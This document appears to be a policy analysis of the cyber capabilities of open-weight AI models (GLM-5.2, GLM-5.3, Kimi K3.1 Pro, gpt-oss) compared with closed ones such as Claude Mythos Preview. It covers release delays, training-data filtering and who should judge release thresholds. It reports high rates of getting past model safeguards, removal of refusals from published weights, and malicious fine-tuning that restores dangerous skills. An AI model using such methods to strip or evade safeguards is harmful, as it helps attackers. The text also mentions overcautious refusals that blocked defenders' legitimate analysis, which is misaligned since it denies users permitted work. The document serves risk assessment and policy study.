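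Open-weight models had been catching up at hacking before Kimi K3. UK AISI put GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind closed models, compared with six to ten months for the open models of 2025. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) put it level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. A long run on the range cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and about $85 with Opus 4.6, so more people could afford the same ability.

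### GLM-5.3 and Claude Mythos Preview

Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 at the end of August, after a two-week delay for safety work. CAISI published its assessment on 17 September and called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model. On 29 September, Anthropic published a comparison with Claude Mythos Preview, which it had withheld from the public in April because of the model's hacking ability. GLM-5.3 built working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56 (Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3*).

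Those are success rates of 12.2% and 13.7%. If the attempts were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from about three points in GLM-5.3's favour to about six points in Mythos Preview's. The test therefore cannot show which model is better at this task. If the attempts were repeated tries at a smaller number of flaws, the uncertainty is greater.

Other tests suggest that GLM-5.3 had not caught up in everything. It completed three of Irregular's 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that this was Irregular's best result for an openly available model, but that GLM-5.3 still trailed the leading models. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that its score on Epoch AI's index of hacking ability matched those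 of closed models from six to seven months earlier. Counted from August, that would be January or February, before Mythos Preview existed. GLM-5.3 may be about as good as Mythos Preview at building exploits but worse at carrying out a whole attack.

Anthropic sells closed models, so it stands to gain if customers and governments think open ones are dangerous. Lawfare repeats a claim by an unnamed source close to the Trump administration that leading AI companies or their allies lobby for a ban on open weights every three to five months. Amodei denies that Anthropic has ever advocated one. Anthropic's commercial interest is a good reason to look for evidence from others. CAISI tested GLM-5.3 separately, and Japan's AI Safety Institute found that the model's ability to develop attack code was more than twice its predecessor's, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価*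 (2026). These results make it very unlikely that Anthropic invented the improvement, but they don't confirm that GLM-5.3 nearly equals Mythos Preview.

Anthropic also criticised GLM-5.3's safeguards. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past them in 64% to 100% of simulated tests but never worked against Claude models with their safeguards on. This difference matters less than it seems, because people who have a model's weights can remove even strong refusals. Other closed models may also be easier to misuse than Claude. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that the nonprofit Far.ai found hundreds of ways past the safeguards of xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, each of which worked on many kinds of request.

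### Why Anthropic held Mythos Preview back

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos Preview but did not put it on general sale. It gave the model to selected defenders through a programme called Project Glasswing, as Chmura (2026), in *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*, describes. Its reasoning had roughly four steps:

1. Mythos Preview could build sophisticated exploits from start to finish without human help.
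2. Other developers would soon have similar models, and some might not try to prevent misuse.
3. If attackers had such a model before defenders had repaired their systems, the damage could be severe.
4. Giving the model to trusted defenders first would let them repair some of the flaws in time.

Evidence so far supports the first two steps. UK AISI says Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it has seen. Z.ai published GLM-5.3 less than five months after Anthropic's announcement.

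There is also some evidence for the fourth. Fasano and colleagues write that the defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. The defenders still had to repair them, and we can't tell from the total how many they repaired before GLM-5.3 came out or how many an older model would have found. A column in Lawfare doubted that limiting Mythos Preview or GPT-5.5 to an approved group for 90 days would achieve as much as people hoped.

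Most of the dispute is about the third step. Chmura expected attacks to increase in the following months, as AI shortened the time between finding a flaw and exploiting it.

### Whether an open release would have been "more or less fine"

Nathan Lambert, who writes the Interconnects AI newsletter, rejected the third step in early October. He pointed out that GLM-5.3 had reached the level people had feared in Mythos Preview, and that more than a month after Z.ai published the weights, there was little public evidence that much had changed. He concluded that the world would have been "more or less fine" if someone had accidentally released Mythos Preview's weights in April. He expected more attacks, but thought they would accelerate an existing trend rather than mark a sudden change.

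The main weakness of this argument is that defenders had spent almost five months using Mythos Preview to find flaws before GLM-5.3 came out. If Mythos Preview's weights had been public in April, attackers would have had the model on the same day as defenders, with those flaws still unrepaired. A quiet September is therefore at least as consistent with Anthropic's plan having worked as with the danger having been small. A month is also a short time for attackers to plan and carry out an attack and for the victim to discover and report it.

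Later in October, developers disclosed a series of critical flaws in widely used software, and people began to call the month "Black October". On the 30th, Lambert wrote in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026) that he still largely stood by his earlier writing but was nervous about it, and was no longer sure "fine" was the right word. He now expected a costly period in which the industry would have to change how it works with software. He also gave more credit to AI safety researchers who had predicted a new era of instability without exaggerating it.

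Some of the disagreement is about words. Lambert objected to claims like the podcast host Rob Wiblin's that it would be "an actual disaster" if Mythos Preview fell into criminals' hands. Anthropic's announcement said only that the consequences of such abilities spreading "could be severe". If extra break-ins cost companies tens of billions of dollars over a year, one person might call that severe and another might call it an acceleration. Neither side said in advance how much damage would prove it right, or by when.

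A disclosed flaw is one that somebody has found and reported, usually so that people can repair it. A surge in disclosures is what one would expect if defenders were using AI well, but also if attackers had found the flaws first. Lambert cites a report that the specialists who respond to attacks are under strain, and thinks this looks like the system working. It could equally mean that they have little capacity left for a larger wave of attacks.

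Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* gives another reason for waiting, which is that criminal hacking would cause visible damage gradually. Criminals already hack hundreds of people every day, so a government would see an increase and could act before it became a catastrophe. This is a reasonable argument against restricting models too early, though it would not apply to a pandemic, which could spread widely before anyone understood the cause. But if the hackers were using an open-weight model, the government could only limit later releases and help people repair their systems.

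### Saxe's case against restriction

Joshua Saxe, a security researcher, thinks that restricting models makes people less safe. He set out his position on 1 July, before GLM-5.3, in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* (2026). The main steps are these:

1. Attackers and defenders can use the same models, and defenders can search their software for flaws before they release it.
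2. Defenders are more numerous, have more computing power and control the systems under attack.
3. Skilled, well-funded attackers can already break into any organisation they want, so defenders have more to gain from AI.
4. Attackers also have open-weight models, which are only a few months behind and which they can adapt and run without anyone watching.
5. Restricting the best closed models therefore costs defenders more than attackers.

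The second step is true of defenders as a whole, but an attacker needs only one weak target, and a large bank's computing power does little to protect a small hospital. Large companies that write widely used software can protect others by fixing it, but only if those others install the fixes.

The third step is convincing for skilled attackers and less so for everyone else. A criminal who can't break into a well-run company today might be able to with a capable model, just as in biology a novice may gain more than an expert. Saxe himself takes this danger seriously. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, he describes how criminals could manage teams of AI agents on their own machines, and argues that this could deeply change an underground economy in which no single task is the bottleneck.

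The fourth step is a strong argument against keeping a closed model restricted for long, but it was weaker in April, when no downloadable model was as good as Mythos Preview. If attackers prefer models that nobody monitors, publishing a stronger model would help them more than selling access to it.

Saxe accepts that stronger American open-weight models would make attackers more capable. He still wants American companies to publish them, because he thinks it would be far more dangerous for democracies to run their important computer systems with models that the Chinese government indirectly controls. This is a reason to have good American open-weight models in general, but it doesn't show that a company should publish one that is much better at hacking than anything people can already download, if it could publish a slightly weaker one that did the same everyday work.

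For closed models, Saxe favours wide access combined with monitoring and a rapid response to abuse. This is fairly close to Anthropic's approach, which also depends on the developer's ability to watch what people do. They differ mainly over how many defenders should get the model at first. In *Banning Mythos represents a basic misunderstanding of AI cybersecurity*, Saxe worries about start-ups and independent researchers, who build tools for defenders and lose out when AI developers tighten safeguards or send security questions to a weaker model. A programme for selected organisations will tend to leave them out, because its organisers are likely to begin with companies they already know.

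Another Lawfare column goes further and calls keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle". It says governments should prepare for a time when everybody can run a model as capable as Mythos 5 on a desktop computer. That may well be right in the long run, but UK AISI describes the lag between closed and open models as preparation time for defenders, and a weapons limit might add a few months to that time.

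### How long repairs take

Whether a few months is enough depends on how quickly people repair their systems. Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* looks at flaws that developers have fixed but whose fixes have not reached every user. Its example is the Firefox browser, which it describes as close to the best case for defenders because updates download automatically. Even for Firefox, the median time from a fix to its release was 19 days. Companies typically take many weeks or months to repair the software they run.

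These delays matter more as attackers get faster. Suppose attackers need 30 days to turn a known flaw into a working attack. Firefox users who get the fix after 19 days are safe, while a company that takes 60 days is exposed for 30. If AI cuts the attackers' time to one day, the Firefox users are exposed for 18 days and the company for 59. Defenders could compensate by patching faster, but AI helps less with that because a company may have to test an update and interrupt its business to install it.

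Epoch AI studied the same delay and used an open-weight model, GLM-5.3, to produce a working exploit for Firefox, so the danger is not limited to the closed models in Anthropic's study. Lambert points out that a real attacker would still have to get people to visit a particular website, and that several things have to go right before such a flaw does any harm. That is a fair reason not to equate an exploit with an attack, though criminals have long experience with the remaining steps.

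Repairing software is much quicker than vaccinating a population, but Saxe notes that attackers get into most networks through familiar weaknesses, such as software with known flaws and accounts with too many privileges. Organisations have left these in place for years despite plenty of advice, so a model that is better at finding new flaws may not help them much.

### The Hugging Face breach

The clearest example of open weights helping defenders is an attack in July 2026, when OpenAI's closed models autonomously tried to break into Hugging Face. The Decoder reports that Hugging Face fended them off, but that it took real effort and the help of open-weight models. One of these was GLM-5.2, according to The Next Web.

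A downloaded model has practical advantages for this kind of work. Investigators have to show the model the attacker's code and commands, and a closed model may refuse to help because its filters misclassify this as an attack. The records may also contain passwords or customers' data, which can make them hard to share with an outside provider. eWeek's *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* makes a similar point about code and vulnerability reports that cannot easily leave a company's systems. In an emergency, a company may not have time to apply for an exemption or negotiate a contract.

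Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in is good evidence that capable open-weight models should exist, but weaker evidence against a weapons limit. GLM-5.2 never gained full control of the software in the July exploit tests, and on average it got only a third of the way through the simulated network attack. The investigation evidently did not require an open-weight model that does better on these tests, so Hugging Face could still have used GLM-5.2 under a limit set somewhere above its level.

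Delangue has argued that the systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. The Next Web reports that Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, an AI safety organisation, called this overstated. Hugging Face has engineers skilled in using these models, which many organisations lack. A defence that works at Hugging Face will spread only if someone turns it into a product that a school or a small company can use.

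### What evidence would separate these views

Lawfare suggests that before deciding on a policy, governments could track how many previously unknown flaws come to light with each new model, how serious they are, whether companies fix them, and what people can find with older and open-weight models. Some of the findings would support Anthropic's position, and others would support Lambert's or Saxe's.

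| Evidence | Result that would favour holding strong models back at first | Result that would favour wider release |
|---|---|---|
| Testing older and open-weight models on the flaws found through Project Glasswing | They miss most of the serious ones | They find most of the serious ones |
| Repairs to those flaws | Most were in place before GLM-5.3 came out | Few were, even after months of private access |
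| Successful attacks since August 2026 | A clear rise above the earlier trend, especially where repairs are slow | No rise above the earlier trend |
| Serious flaws found by defenders outside the selected group | Few, even with GLM-5.3 available | Many, followed by quick repairs |

Some of these results would be ambiguous. If few repairs were in place by August, Saxe could say that private access had achieved little, and Anthropic could say that defenders had needed more time. It would help to know whether organisations in Project Glasswing made repairs faster than similar organisations outside it.

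Figures for successful attacks will be the hardest to interpret. People who run a downloaded model leave no record with its developer, so investigators may never learn which model, if any, an attacker used. A lack of attacks publicly linked to GLM-5.3 is therefore weak evidence that it has done no harm. A rise in attacks would not be enough to show that GLM-5.3 was responsible, since closed models were improving at the same time. Investigators could make the figures more useful by reporting how soon after disclosure attackers began using each flaw, because AI should shorten that time if it is helping them much.

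Testing older models on the Glasswing flaws would be quicker than waiting for an attack. The testers would need models whose training ended before anyone disclosed the flaws, since a newer model might remember them. If Opus 4.6 or GLM-5.2 could find most of the serious flaws, keeping Mythos Preview private gave defenders much less time than Anthropic thought. If they found almost none, Lambert would struggle to explain why an open release in April would have been fine.

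## What open-weight developers did as models came near the limit

OpenAI, Z.ai and Moonshot have each had to decide what to do with an open-weight model that might give serious help with weapons or hacking. OpenAI trained copies of its model to be as dangerous as possible before deciding to publish the original. Z.ai held its weights back for two weeks, and Moonshot removed some material from its model's training data. All three then published their models. Their conduct is better evidence than a signature on an open letter, because developers give up time, effort or capability when they test, delay or weaken a model.

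### OpenAI's worst-case test

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and a smaller model, gpt-oss-20b. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two questions the company asked before the release. The first, about an absolute threshold, was whether attackers could train the larger model to reach "High" capability in biology and chemistry, or in hacking. The second, about marginal risk, was whether the release would significantly advance the biological abilities of open models.

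*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes "malicious fine-tuning", in which researchers trained copies of gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. The altered model still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was below "High" capability in both fields. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that gpt-oss-120b had not reached "High" either. OpenAI kept the altered copies private.

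This is a much harder test than trying the model as published. Few attackers have OpenAI's computers and training methods, so if OpenAI could not get the model to "High", most criminals probably couldn't have either. But OpenAI could only use the methods of 2025, and people can go on training the published weights for as long as copies exist, so someone may later make gpt-oss more capable than OpenAI did.

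The margin was also narrow in places. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) notes that gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's closed model o3 on a test of practical biology knowledge. A month before releasing gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI had treated ChatGPT agent as "High" in biology without definitive evidence that it had reached that level. The two decisions can be consistent if ChatGPT agent was clearly more capable than o3. Still, a developer that restricts a closed product when it is unsure ought to be at least as cautious with weights it can't recall. A stated safety margin for open releases would make results this close easier to judge.

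OpenAI found that another open-weight model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss-120b on most of its biology tests. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might slightly increase open models' biological abilities but would not substantially advance them. According to Zhang, DeepSeek's R1-0528 and Moonshot's Kimi K2 did about as well as gpt-oss on the practical biology test, and the best models came within five percentage points of human experts' estimated score.

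The reassuring answer to the second question therefore depended partly on what DeepSeek and Moonshot had already released. If they had released nothing, the same model might have looked like a large advance. This dependence mattered less for OpenAI than it would have for a developer with only a relative limit, because OpenAI's first question didn't depend on anyone else's models.

### GLM-5.2, published without a safety framework

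Z.ai published GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. SaferAI, an AI safety organisation, later tested it on hacking and biology and put it a few months behind two closed models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking tasks and none of the biology tasks that had both peaceful and dangerous uses. Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the hacking tests on it. The Next Web, citing TechCrunch for these results, also reported that Z.ai released GLM-5.2 without a safety framework and did not answer TechCrunch's questions.

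The refusals matter mostly for casual misuse, because a model that never refuses also helps people who wouldn't know how to remove a safeguard. The biology finding is more worrying for a weapons limit. GPT-5.5 came out in spring 2026, so a model a few months behind it would roughly match the closed models of the previous winter. Those models were newer than Claude Opus 4, the 2025 model for which Anthropic first said it could not rule out significant help with known weapons.

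If SaferAI's estimate is right, Z.ai published a model that Anthropic would probably have released only with extra safeguards. The comparison is rough, since a lag in months on one set of tests may not hold on another, and Anthropic's caution about Opus 4 did not prove that Opus 4 was dangerous. But Z.ai published nothing that would let an outsider rule out that its own model was dangerous.

Outside testers were also too late to affect the decision to release. CAISI (2026) finished its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 8 July, 22 days after the model became available to download. If it had found a serious danger, it could only have warned people. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI concluded that the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities".

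### Two weeks for GLM-5.3

Z.ai behaved differently two months later, when it announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. It began selling access but held back the weights for about two weeks because of the model's hacking ability, which it wrote in the model card had "developed faster than we expected". During the delay, it limited the most sensitive functions to selected security partners and added safeguards meant to reject malicious requests. Li Zixuan of Z.ai described the delay as two weeks of comprehensive security assessment, IT之家 (2026) reports.

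eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026) quotes Gabriel Wagner, a governance researcher at Concordia AI, as saying this was the first time to his knowledge that a Chinese lab was "publicly justifying a delayed open release of model weights with safety considerations". Other labs may have delayed releases without giving a reason, but the public explanation was new. It is also a useful precedent, because people can now ask why if Z.ai or a rival does not delay the next model that makes a similar jump.

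On 17 August, Greg Brockman of OpenAI warned that open-weight models with hacking skills near the best available would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape", and linked to the GLM-5.3 announcement. OpenAI had signed the industry letter in favour of open weights three weeks earlier. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, which reports the warning, contrasts Z.ai's temporary restrictions with the lasting ones at OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using their models most capable of building exploits.

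Z.ai's own training partly caused the problem. It added tasks that rewarded the model for finding flaws, and the model became better at exploiting them than Z.ai had intended. The model scored 54.4% on one exploit benchmark, up from 24.4% for GLM-5.2, compared with 78.0% for Claude Mythos 5.

GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, so all of this rise came from further training. Anyone who had downloaded GLM-5.2 in June already had the starting point. Most people could not repeat what Z.ai did, because they lack its expertise and its large collection of training tasks, but a well-funded group might. Testing GLM-5.2 as published would have missed this potential, which OpenAI's worst-case method is designed to look for.

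### What the delay could achieve

Z.ai published the weights on 28 August. Cornelißen (2026) writes in *GLM-5.3: offene Gewichte, 217 GB Minimum* that outsiders cannot judge what the two-week delay achieved. The model card lists three hacking benchmarks, but it includes no results from the security assessment and no test of help with biological or chemical weapons. Z.ai may have found nothing worrying, or found something and fixed it. It had announced the length of the delay at the start, which suggests it expected to publish the weights regardless of what the assessment found.

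The delay could have helped defenders repair their software before everyone had the model. Z.ai said its models had found 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects, and it offered to scan others. But two weeks is a short time to get fixes to users. Even for Firefox, which updates itself, the median time from a fix to its release was 19 days, so a flaw fixed on the day of the announcement would typically still have been open in users' browsers when the weights came out.

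Z.ai's licence also requires a business to pass a Z.ai security review before using GLM-5.3 commercially if the business offers models as a service and has more than $10 billion in revenue over twelve months. This does little to prevent misuse, because the condition covers only the largest cloud companies, which probably already have the best monitoring, and a criminal would ignore it. Z.ai published a smaller version, GLM-5.3-Flash, under a standard licence without the condition.

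Cornelißen thinks the release helped attackers less than the headlines suggested. Even the most compressed version of GLM-5.3 takes up 217 gigabytes, and anyone who could afford the hardware could also have paid about $20 for access to a commercial model. The cost comparison is right, but a commercial provider can refuse requests, keep records and close the account. Cornelißen shows how refusals also affect defenders, using the example of a software maintainer whose commercial model refused to analyse a flaw in the maintainer's own code.

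Axios reports that Z.ai, despite its restrictions, acknowledged it could not control how people used or modified the model once the weights were public.

### Moonshot removes hacking material

Moonshot went further than Z.ai by changing what the model learned. It announced Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October, and TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) confirms that it published the weights in early November. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as Kimi K3 with much more training. The company had noticed that hacking ability rose steadily as this training increased.

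According to Maier (2026) in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Moonshot traced the rise in the model's hacking ability to security-related text in the data from the middle stage of training and to a set of security tasks that the model practised on later. Moonshot removed both from the version it meant to publish and kept the general programming tasks. Maier says nobody had trained the model to hack on purpose, though the ability was not entirely accidental because the training included security tasks.

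AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) reports that Moonshot aimed to avoid releasing open weights that would extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability". The company also argued that capability should spread gradually and that open access helps defenders, especially those with old software that rarely gets a security review. It said K3.1 Pro was behind closed models that had been public for at least three months.

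To measure the effect, Moonshot compared the released model with a similar version trained on the full data. Its in-house test measures whether a model can exploit real, recently disclosed software flaws in a controlled environment, and counts a success if any of three attempts works. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) also gives scores for two other models.

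| Model | Tasks solved | Equivalent on a test of 21 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% | 7 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% | 17 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% | 18 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the removal | 90.5% | 19 |

All four percentages are consistent with a test of 21 tasks, though the real test may have been larger. If it had 21, the model completed two fewer tasks with the data removed, a difference that could easily be luck. The rise from 7 tasks to 17 is too large to be luck, so the evidence that K3.1 Pro is more dangerous than K3 is much stronger than the evidence that the filtering made the model safer.

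Taken at face value, the scores imply that the extra training added 57.2 percentage points to K3's score and the filtering removed 9.5 of them, or about a sixth. The released model fails about twice as often as the unfiltered one but succeeds about 2.4 times as often as K3. It still seems useful for ordinary work, since Moonshot reports a score of 65.7% on a test of programming agents, just behind Claude Opus 5.5's 66.4%. Without a programming score for the unfiltered version, it isn't clear how much usefulness the filtering removed.

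### One release under different limits

Whether the filtering made the release acceptable depends on the limit. The percentages chosen for the first three rules below are only illustrations.

| Rule | As released (81.0%) | Without the removal (90.5%) |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute limit at 50% | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Absolute limit at 85% | Allowed | Forbidden |
| At most 25 points above Kimi K3 | Forbidden | Forbidden |
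| No higher than DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | Allowed | Forbidden |
| No higher than the best closed model | Allowed, by Moonshot's account | Unclear |

Moonshot's term "absolute frontier" is misleading. It means the most capable model of any kind, open or closed, and that level rises whenever a closed developer improves its models, so the rule is relative. An absolute threshold would be a fixed score, and filtering would have changed the decision only if that score lay between 81.0% and 90.5%.

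Constantin reads the aim more strictly, as not pushing the limits of what freely available models can do. On Moonshot's own test, the release meets that aim too, because DeepSeek's open model scored higher. The unfiltered version would have beaten DeepSeek's model, so the release met the stricter aim only because of the filtering. But the filtered model scored only one task lower than DeepSeek's, if the test had just 21 tasks.

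Whether a model meets Moonshot's rule also depends on the test. GLM-5.3 would have met it on the exploit benchmark, where it scored far below the best closed models. It would have broken the rule on CyberGym, the benchmark for finding flaws, where it scored 84.5% against 83.8% for the best closed model in Z.ai's comparison. CyberGym has 1,507 tasks, so the lead was about ten tasks and could have been chance. A developer following a rule like Moonshot's needs to say which tests count and how large a lead is meaningful.

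Moonshot's rule is most useful as a promised delay. If open models stay three months behind closed ones, defenders with access to the closed models get three months to find and repair flaws. That helps, given how long repairs take, and it is much longer than Z.ai's two weeks. But the rule doesn't limit how capable open models can become. If closed models become able to break into almost any company, the rule would let Moonshot publish a model with the same ability three months later.

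The rule would also be a poor one for biological weapons, since defences such as vaccines take much longer than three months. Moonshot stated its aim only for cyber capability, so the rule doesn't show what the company would do with a model that gave serious help with biological weapons.

The figures are hard to reconcile with "gradually". Moonshot was due to publish K3's weights by 27 July, and its score on the in-house test then rose from 33.3% to 81.0% in the 100 days to 4 November. In July, UK AISI / CAISI had found K3 much worse at hacking than the leading closed models. Moonshot could reply that DeepSeek had already taken open models to 85.7%, so its own release was not the large step. Relative limits usually have this problem, because each developer can point to the one before it.

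### What outsiders found

Maier points out that outsiders could not check Moonshot's main comparison because the company ran it on its own test. The best outside evidence came in December, about a month after the weights were public. UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the two models did about equally well on three new simulated networks with stronger defences than earlier ones. Neither model completed the hardest network.

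This supports Moonshot's claim about its position. Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June, so K3.1 Pro's weights came out about five months after a closed model of similar hacking ability. Raschka's figures put K3.1 Pro only 64 days behind on general ability when its weights came out. Effective filtering would explain the longer lag in hacking, but K3 was also weaker at hacking than at other things, before Moonshot had removed anything.

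The same result looks much worse under an absolute limit. UK AISI concludes that the gap between open and closed models has broadly held while downloadable models have become better at hacking. In April, Anthropic considered Mythos Preview too dangerous for general sale. By November, anyone could download a model that matched a later model in the same family on these tests. Moonshot stayed within its own limit, but Anthropic would probably say that it crossed the more important, absolute one.

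Timing is a weakness here too, because UK AISI's results on K3.1 Pro came after the weights were released. With K3, UK AISI and CAISI had published their findings a few days before the weights were due, which at least gave Moonshot a chance to reconsider. Moonshot sold access to K3.1 Pro for nearly two weeks before it published the weights, and testers could have used that time if the company had made the release depend on their results.

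### How well filtering lasts

Filtering dangerous material out of the training data is one of the few safeguards that could still protect people after a developer publishes the weights. To restore the missing knowledge, an attacker has to find suitable material and train the model on it, which takes more work than removing the model's refusals.

*Deep Ignorance* (2025) tests the idea on models with 6.9 billion parameters, some trained on filtered data and some on unfiltered. The strictest filter removed 8.42% of the documents from the main stage of training and 9.36% from a later stage. One version combined this filter with two safeguards added after training and achieved state-of-the-art tamper resistance, meaning it was unusually hard to train the unwanted ability back in.

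That is encouraging for open weights, but filtering has limits. Kimi K3.1 Pro has about 400 times as many parameters, and a model that large may be able to use the remaining facts to work out some of what a filter removed. A filtered model can also read whatever a user gives it, including material from the web, so filtering protects less against information that is easy to look up. A filter that removes one document in twelve will probably also remove some harmless science.

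Filtering is likely to work better for biological weapons than for hacking. A developer can leave out specialised work on dangerous viruses and still have a model that writes good software and explains most of biology, but hacking draws on the same knowledge as ordinary programming. Moonshot's 81.0% fits this, since the model kept most of its ability to exploit flaws even after the company removed the material specifically about security.

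Moonshot also filtered late in training. K3.1 Pro builds on Kimi K3, which Moonshot had finished training before it began filtering, so it removed material only from the additional stages. Whatever K3 had learned about hacking remained in the model. The most strictly filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* were trained on filtered data from the beginning. To do the same, Moonshot would have had to train a new base model, which is far more expensive than adjusting the last stages.

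Someone with the weights could now try to put the security training back. Moonshot's unfiltered version, which had the missing material and scored 90.5%, gives an idea of what they might gain. Tse and colleagues would judge an open-weight model by the most a capable group could get out of it, so on their approach 90.5% may be nearer the right figure than 81.0%. Moonshot compared two versions that it had trained itself. A test in OpenAI's style would have involved trying to restore the missing material to the filtered model, which would show whether the filtering gave months of protection or a few days.

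Some safeguards are separate from the model. The Next Web reports that Mistral has released Shieldstral, a small open-weight classifier that screens text and images against rules written in plain language. A company that hosts an open-weight model for its customers could use the classifier to block dangerous requests. This would help with careless or dishonest customers, but an attacker running a private copy of a model would leave the classifier out.

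### Delaying a release and refusing one

None of these developers permanently withheld its weights because of weapons uplift. OpenAI decided that gpt-oss was below its limit, Z.ai waited, and Moonshot published a slightly weaker model. Zhang cites Anthropic's Mythos as a case where crossing a high threshold meant no public release at all. But Anthropic sells closed models and would not have published those weights anyway, so the case shows a developer limiting who can use its model rather than giving up an open release.

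A permanent refusal to release a model might also be hard to see, because a developer could drop a planned release without announcing it or give cost or competition as the reason. The lack of a clear case is therefore only weak evidence that open-weight developers would never refuse. Perhaps none has yet built a model it believed was over its own limit.

Relative limits make that situation rare. A developer whose models trail the best closed ones will nearly always satisfy a rule against extending the frontier, and developers further behind hardly need to think about it. Amazon's Ergo, for instance, was 177 days behind on general ability in early December. Under its own rule, Moonshot would have to withhold a model only if it overtook the closed developers at hacking or, if it treats the three-month gap as a commitment, came within three months of them.

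The steps also cost Z.ai and Moonshot fairly little, since both companies sold access to their models while people waited for the weights and could still advertise an open model. Moonshot had other reasons to be careful. A week before its announcement, China had proposed export controls that would ban the export of AI technology for generating malware and restrict tools for finding vulnerabilities, AsiaOne reports. A company that expected such rules might have removed hacking material even without a weapons limit of its own.

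Still, both companies acted unexpectedly, given their earlier releases, and both cited the danger of hacking. Z.ai's next large model will be a better test, because the framework it wrote with Concordia AI came out in November, after GLM-5.3. Under the framework, developers should suspend the release of a model in the red zone, for biological dangers as well as hacking. Z.ai could show that it intends to follow this rule by publishing its biology results, and the score that would have stopped the release, before it publishes the weights.

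## Who would decide that a model has crossed the limit

Z.ai's framework would suspend the release of a model in the red zone, but Z.ai would decide which zone its own model was in. Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI also judge their own models against limits they wrote. Anthropic, for example, decided for itself what a result of 1.97 in an expert trial meant against a limit of 2. Two companies could accept the same limit, build equally dangerous models and reach opposite verdicts without either breaking its promise, so the limit would bind them only if they also accepted a judge.

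Something like this may have happened in 2025. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with extra safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would give serious help with weapons. *Beyond the Binary* points out that DeepSeek's open-weight R1, updated that May, scored higher than Opus 4 on general benchmarks, yet DeepSeek released it with minimal restrictions. A model with higher general ability isn't necessarily better at biology, so R1 may have been less dangerous than Opus 4, but no outside body was responsible for finding out.

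### Self-assessment, advice and the power to block

A developer can judge its own model, a government institute can test the model and advise the developer, or a regulator can have the power to block a release.

| Arrangement | Who makes the decision | If the model is closed | If the developer publishes the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-assessment | The developer | The developer can correct a mistake later | A mistake is permanent |
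| Testing and advice | The developer, after hearing from an institute | Test results are useful even after the launch | Test results can change the decision only if they arrive before publication |
| Power to block | A regulator | The regulator can stop a launch or order a withdrawal | The regulator can stop publication but cannot undo it |

The developer knows its model best. It can start testing before outsiders know the model exists, and it has the computers to train a dangerous version for testing, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. But it also profits from the release. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel say OpenAI's approach seems sensible but object that the company compared gpt-oss with a "moving target" of existing models and had no external oversight. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba published open-weight models of similar ability without presenting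 comparable evaluations. They may have tested their models privately, but outsiders had no way to verify this.

A law can make self-assessment stricter without replacing it. The proposed Great American AI Act would require large developers to write and publish their own thresholds for catastrophic risk, and to report on each new model by the time they deploy it, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Outsiders could then compare a company's conduct with its published thresholds, though the company would still set them.

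A government institute can run the same tests on models from rival companies, and it may have information that no company has. *Beyond the Binary* suggests pairing these institutes with national security agencies so that they can use classified data. This would help in particular with nuclear risks, which OpenAI stopped tracking partly because much of the relevant knowledge is classified. But an institute that only advises depends on the developer to provide early access and act on the results. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2, for example, came too late to affect the release.

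Many campaigners want the government to have more power than that. In a September letter to the Senate, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups asked for binding government safety standards and compulsory, independent audits. Representative Sara Jacobs stated the principle as "No industry gets to police itself" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). But a regulator can also make mistakes, and may act for political reasons.

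### Why the decision has to come before release

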